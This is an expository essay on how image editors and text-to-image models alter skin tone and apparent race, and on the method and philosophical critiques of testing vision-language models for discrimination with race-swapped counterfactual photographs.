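*TrueSkin* gives evidence that hairstyle and skin tone are linked in FLUX.1-dev, a model that generates pictures from text alone. The study prompted three text-to-image models for people with one of six skin tones, while varying the hairstyle, clothes, lighting and background. When the prompt for FLUX.1-dev mentioned braided hair, the skin tended to come out darker, even if "pale" was the only skin tone in the prompt. The paper shows an example but doesn't report how often this happened.

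In *TrueSkin*, FLUX.1-dev produced pale skin on request in 49 of 200 pictures (24.5%). It succeeded in 33 of the 40 pictures (82.5%) whose prompts mentioned things like snow or night, but in only 10% of the other 160. Part of this difference may come from the labelling guide, which describes pale skin as looking almost colourless in low light, so annotators may have been readier to call a face pale in a night scene. Training another model, SDXL, on the *TrueSkin* pictures raised its success rate over all six tones only from 61% to 65%.

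### Written instructions and latent directions

Text-guided editors and GAN latent directions can both change more of a face than intended, because the instruction or direction specifies only one change and the model determines the rest from what it learned from its training pictures. For example, a GAN direction for age can add glasses, and an instruction to give someone a bob can straighten their curly hair.

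The remedies are also somewhat alike. Adding a description to an instruction and using projection both protect only the features that somebody thought to name, and both weaken the edit. With projection, the angle between the two directions shows in advance how much longer the step must be to compensate. Nobody can calculate beforehand how much a description will weaken the edit, so Seo and colleagues had to measure it.

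Users of the newer editors can ask in plain words for a feature to stay the same, without collecting labels or fitting a boundary. They also don't need to invert the photograph, a step that could itself change apparent ethnicity in GANs. But the newer editors still redraw the face. For most of them, the edited face's similarity to other photographs of the same person, averaged over the four edits, was 22% to 33% lower than the original photograph's. Nair and colleagues advise against longer sequences of edits because similarity falls further with each one.

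A latent direction is easier to inspect than an instruction because it is a fixed list of numbers, which a researcher can apply to thousands of faces at any strength and compare with other directions. An instruction has no strength setting and may change two faces in different ways. The result can also depend on the random noise the model starts from. Seo and colleagues used one fixed starting point for each editor, so their test can't show whether the same edit would have kept the person's skin tone with different starting noise.

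A generator trained on FFHQ can link skin tone only with things visible in those face photographs, such as lip size or lighting. Text-guided editors learn from captioned pictures of every kind, so they can also link it with jobs, weather and places. An audit that tested only hair and age edits would have missed the woman whose skin became lighter when an editor made her a chief executive.

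## Testing for discrimination with race-swapped faces

Photo editors sometimes change a person's apparent race when nobody asked them to. Researchers who test AI systems for discrimination make the same change on purpose. They edit one photograph so that the person appears to belong to several racial groups, show each version to the system, and compare its answers. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

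1. A system discriminates if its output changes when only a person's race changes.
2. An edited face differs from the original only in race.
3. So if the output changes with the edit, the system discriminates.

The first premise comes from audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched job applications from candidates of different races. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), many social scientists regard these studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination, and the same causal idea appears in US law and in formal definitions of fair algorithms. In symbols, the effect of race is the average over cases i of

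Yᵢ(Black, x) − Yᵢ(white, x),

where Y is the outcome and x stands for everything else about the case. The same x appears in both terms. In a test with faces, x includes the person's clothes, pose, age and expression, and the second premise holds only if the edit leaves all of these alone.

### Ten versions of each photograph

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, applied this test to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They chose 48 photographs of people at work, eight each of chief executives, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. They used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each photograph, with one man and one woman for each of five apparent races or ethnicities (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). Unlike the matched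 faces made with transects and race directions, which are entirely synthetic, these were edited from real photographs.

The editor received the same instruction every time except for the target group. It was to change skin tone and subtle facial features but keep the background, lighting, clothes, pose, expression and approximate age. It could change hairstyle and accessories if necessary to make the edited face look coherent, but was to avoid stereotypes.

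Chen and colleagues checked the 480 pictures with software. The average difference between images was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the edits stayed mostly within the face. In a subset of the pictures, GPT-4o named the intended race in 97.9% of cases and the intended gender in all of them. The facial expression differed from the usual one for that photograph in 12.1% of the versions.

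These checks provide little evidence about what else changed inside the face. An edit that made someone look five years older or more tired would pass the first two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perceived age may have shifted, and they report no human ratings.

They put three kinds of question to the models:

- **Choosing between two versions.** The model saw two versions of one photograph and chose who seemed to have the higher income, who seemed better educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Each pair appeared twice with the order reversed, and the researchers kept only consistent choices.
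- **Judging one picture.** The model picked a salary bracket or an education level for the person shown.
- **Setting a salary.** The model played a hiring manager, read a short biography without names or gendered pronouns, saw a portrait, and recommended a salary. Each occupation had 50 biographies and 80 portraits, which gives 4,000 combinations.

### What the models answered

For each question about pairs, the ten groups formed 45 pairings. The table shows how often a model chose the group it favoured in each pairing, averaged over all pairings. A model choosing at random would score about 56% rather than 50%, because one group in each pairing comes out slightly ahead by luck.

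| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 93% | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| Better educated | 92% | 89% | 68% | 75% |
| More comfortable to approach | 68% | 72% | 76% | 79% |

When asked about income, the models usually chose men over women, and they chose white men most often. They chose nearly every other group over Black women. When asked whom to approach, the models favoured women, but they refused so often that the researchers had to discard 35% of the comparisons on that question.

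These large differences are weaker evidence of discrimination than they look, because the prompt instructed the model to approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes. A model that had learned the stereotypes and followed the prompt would pick the white man as the higher earner.

The prompts for single pictures contain no such instruction. With these prompts, the models placed men in higher salary brackets than women, and mostly placed the other racial groups in lower ones than White people. These gaps were less certain. When Chen and colleagues resampled the photographs to estimate the uncertainty, the average race gap was distinguishable from zero in four of the eight combinations of model and question, and the average gender gap in one.

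To test whether the choice of editing software mattered, the researchers had OpenAI's image editor make the same ten versions of 12 of the photographs, and compared the direction of each salary gap with the first editor's. The direction of the race gaps always matched for Gemini, but for GPT-5 and Qwen it matched only half the time, as expected by chance. The sample was small, but the results suggest that some of the measured race effects depend on how a particular editor draws a face.

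The salary recommendations come closest to a real decision. For each occupation, the researchers tested whether race and gender changed the recommended salary for the same biography and photograph:

| Model | Occupations with a significant race effect | Occupations with a significant gender effect | Race effect, all occupations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | p < 0.001 |
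| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | p = 0.470 |
| GPT-5 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | p = 0.055 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if race had no effect. Llama's recommendations clearly varied with the face. For GPT-5, one of 18 tests (race, gender and their combination in six occupations) had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, about what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues caution that a few extreme salaries, and race effects that differ in direction between jobs, can hide real differences.

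The researchers compared Gemini's answers on the edited photographs, which held the scene fixed, with its answers on VisBias, an earlier set of ordinary photographs. They measured how far the answers for one group departed from the answers overall. On salary, the figure for Black people fell from 19.4 with the ordinary photographs to 3.9 with the edited ones, and the figure for Middle Eastern people fell from 25.8 to 2.1. Much of the apparent response to race in the ordinary photographs may therefore have been a response to clothes and settings. On education, however, the figure for Black people rose from 2.5 to 4.9.

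### Whether race can change alone

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the second premise is false for any edit, however good the software. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes around New York as "Mr. White". A shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for free, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. Like Chen and colleagues' editor, the make-up changes the apparent race of a face.

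Kohler-Hausmann agrees that the shopkeeper discriminates but disagrees about what the make-up changed. Most social scientists hold that race is a social construction, meaning that slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation turned certain bodily features into markers of social rank. On this view, skin colour and facial features are signs of race, but race consists of the social relations and meanings attached to them.

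The test then has a problem under either definition of "race". If the word means only the physical signs, an image editor might be able to change race alone. But disliking those signs with no social meaning attached would be like disliking freckles, which may be mean or irrational but isn't what discrimination laws are meant to prevent. If "race" means the social category, nobody can change it while everything else stays the same, because the category affects what everything else means.

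Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a high school diploma. Segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods in American cities with worse schools, so an employer may interpret the same diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. Two CVs with identical wording can therefore describe candidates who are not equivalent. Similarly, a viewer of Chen and colleagues' photographs may see a suit and a corner office as ordinary for a white man but as a sign of exceptional achievement for a Black woman, even though the suit is identical.

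Causal diagrams draw each feature as a node and each influence as an arrow. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, trace the problem to modularity, the assumption that any arrow can be altered without disturbing the others. One of their examples is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of women. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The usual diagram has an arrow from sex to department and arrows from both to admission, so an analyst can "hold department fixed" and measure the direct effect of sex on admission.

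They reply that such diagrams show parts of a category as if they were its effects. Having a pope and Sunday Mass, for instance, is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, not an effect of being Catholic. If all Catholics stopped going to Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, it would make no sense to ask what effect "being Catholic" still had, since the word would no longer mean the same thing. If a pattern of schooling, work and treatment by others makes up race in the same way, an experimenter cannot remove that pattern and vary race alone.

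This argument is about categories, and one can accept it for society at large but still doubt that it invalidates an experiment on one picture. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves point out that an individual Catholic may skip Mass and remain a Catholic. A researcher can still show a model a Black lawyer and a white lawyer in the same suit, but the argument rules out attributing the difference in the model's answers to race alone.

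Machine-learning researchers often skip this question. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, criticise the field for treating race as a fixed attribute with a handful of possible values, like a column in a spreadsheet. They distinguish several things that a researcher might mean by it, including:

- the race a person identifies with;
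- the box a person ticks on a form;
- the race that others assign on sight, or after hearing an accent or a surname;
- the race a person thinks others see;
- phenotype, meaning visible features such as skin colour, hair texture and nose shape.

A person's self-identified race can differ from the race others observe. Self-identified race is better for studying how people vote, and observed race is better for studying discrimination. A face editor can change only what is visible in the picture. Hanna and colleagues approve of grouping faces by visible features when testing computer vision, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with skin type, but warn researchers not to equate those features with race.

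### Changing one component, and claiming less

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is a social construction but argue that experiments can still be used to study it. If race is a bundle of elements, a researcher can study one element separately. They propose two designs: exposing people to a racial cue, such as a name on a CV, or comparing members of the same group who differ in one element, such as skin tone.

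The element should be changeable, relevant to the question, and closely tied to race. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025), a set of lecture slides on the same argument, uses surnames to illustrate a close tie. For example, about 90% of Americans called Washington are Black, and 98% of those called Yoder are white. The slides also compare Haiti, where skin tone explains more of the economic differences between people than racial and ethnic categories do, with Guatemala, where the categories play a larger role. A test that edits only skin tone could therefore find a strong effect in one country and miss most of the disadvantage in another.

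Kohler-Hausmann answers that the metaphor of a bundle suggests each stick keeps its properties when removed, whereas the effects of skin tone depend on the rest of the bundle. Its effect in isolation may therefore tell us little about the whole. This seems right as a warning against adding up separate effects. A viewer may react to the combination of skin colour, nose shape and hair, so measuring the response to each separately would not give the response to a Black face. The objection is weaker if a researcher only wants to know whether darker skin lowers a recommended salary.

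Another reply is to study the effects of perceived race instead of actual race, as Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. An experimenter cannot change an applicant's race but can change the race an interviewer perceives. This approach suits tests with photographs, because a model given only a picture has no other information about the person's life.

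Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask what perceiving race includes. A prosecutor who sees that a suspect is Black may also form beliefs about the suspect's income or criminal record. If these beliefs are part of perceiving race, a study that gives every suspect the same income and record removes part of what it set out to measure. Researchers may have good reasons to do so, but those reasons then depend on a view about which differences in treatment are unfair, and they should state that view openly. In Chen and colleagues' salary test, the shared biography similarly keeps the model from guessing a candidate's experience from the face.

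Researchers can measure discrimination while treating race as a social construct. In Rose's (2023) economic model, people use visible characteristics to place someone in a racial category, then discriminate by acting on that perception. A researcher first has to measure how strongly the characteristics change the perception. With edited faces, researchers would measure how differently viewers classify the two versions before comparing how a system treats them. GPT-4o's 97.9% is a rough measurement of this kind, but people or the tested models might classify the faces differently.

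Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, decline to infer race from images, arguing that appearance alone doesn't reliably reveal it. They rewrite prompts so that image generators produce a more varied mix of people. Their prompts use racial and ethnic labels because official statistics on occupations do, but they score the resulting pictures only by skin tone, on the Fitzpatrick scale. They also don't claim that meeting a racial target guarantees any particular mix of skin tones.

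If Chen and colleagues followed this example, they would make the narrower claim that Llama recommended different salaries for the same biography when an editor gave the portrait the facial cues that GPT-4o labels Black, Asian or White. They come close to this in discussing the study's limitations, where they describe the results as disparities under one editing procedure and not as a strict separation of causes.

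The narrower claim is still enough to criticise Llama. Kohler-Hausmann thinks audit studies provide evidence of discrimination, but only because most people already believe that candidates with these credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their race. Hardly anyone would defend paying a nurse less because of the face attached to the biography. There is no such shared belief about the question of who looks better paid. White men earn more than Black women on average in the United States, so a model could pick the white man as a statistical guess. Whether it should refuse to guess is a separate moral question.

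A finding of no difference supports much less. The salaries GPT-5 gave hardly varied with the face, but the researchers had removed names and pronouns from the biographies and kept the clothes and setting the same. Real applicants have surnames, schools and addresses, and the test can't show how GPT-5 would respond to those.

### Two rules for the same face

Anyone who edits one attribute of a face has to decide whether to hold all its other features fixed or let only those caused by that attribute change with it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's admissions example involves the same choice. An analyst can assign every applicant to the mathematics department and then compare men with women, or change only the applicants' sex and let their choice of department change as a result.

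Researchers who make causal counterfactual images follow the second rule, using a formula for each effect. Take one photograph of a woman whose skin has a CIELAB lightness of 65 and whose lips have a lightness of 50. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skin pigment also affects the lips, according to

lip lightness = 20 + 0.5 × skin lightness + u,

where u is whatever is peculiar to this woman. The edit then takes three steps:

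1. Work out u from the photograph: 50 − (20 + 32.5) = −2.5.
2. Set skin lightness to its new value, say 45.
3. Recompute the lips with the same u: 20 + 22.5 − 2.5 = 40.

Lip thickness needs separate treatment. Wu and colleagues found that it correlates with skin colour in FFHQ, but darkening someone's skin does not thicken their lips. The two are related because people inherit both. An editor that followed the correlations in its training photographs would also change the lips when it darkened the skin.

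| Feature | Original | Hold the rest fixed | Let effects follow | Follow the correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lightness | 65 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Lip lightness | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Lip thickness | 16 mm | 16 mm | 16 mm | 19 mm |

The first rule makes the woman's lips lighter than her skin, although they were darker before. A model might respond to that odd contrast instead of the skin tone. The second rule avoids the contrast, but the lips as well as the skin could then cause a change in the model's answer. Following the correlations also changes the shape of the face.

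The second rule requires knowing which features affect which others. Biology can provide this information for skin and lip colour. The first rule doesn't work for ethnicity, because apparent ethnicity is visible only through other features. If skin, hair, eyes, nose and lips all stay fixed, the picture doesn't change. Anyone making a race swap therefore has to choose which features to let change.

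Chen and colleagues instruct the editor to change skin and facial features, allow it to change hair, and forbid it to change clothes. Suppose the woman in the photograph is a white lawyer with straight hair, and an editor makes two Black versions of her, one with the same hair and one with braids. A model then recommends $150,000 for the original and for the version with straight hair, but $140,000 for the one with braids. A test that holds hair fixed would show no effect of race, while one that lets hair change would show a penalty of $10,000.

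One family of methods deals with this by separating fair causal paths from unfair ones. As Phenomenal World (2019) describes it, the analyst changes race at the top of a causal diagram, follows the change along every path to the outcome, and keeps only the effects that travel along paths deemed fair. Someone who considers hairstyle irrelevant to legal work would call the path through braids unfair and count the $10,000 as discrimination. But the method needs a causal diagram, and *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) objects that changing race while holding other characteristics fixed doesn't fit the modern understanding of what race does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would add that the social meaning of braids is part of what being Black means in the United States, so no causal arrow connects them.

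*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids modularity by using backtracking counterfactuals. These trace a change in a feature back to the earlier circumstances that would have had to differ, rather than changing the feature and leaving the past as it was. If a woman were of another ethnicity, she would have had other ancestors, and perhaps another school, neighbourhood or job. This approach doesn't assume that race can change by itself, but it extends the edit far beyond the face, since the clothes and the office in the picture might also have to change.
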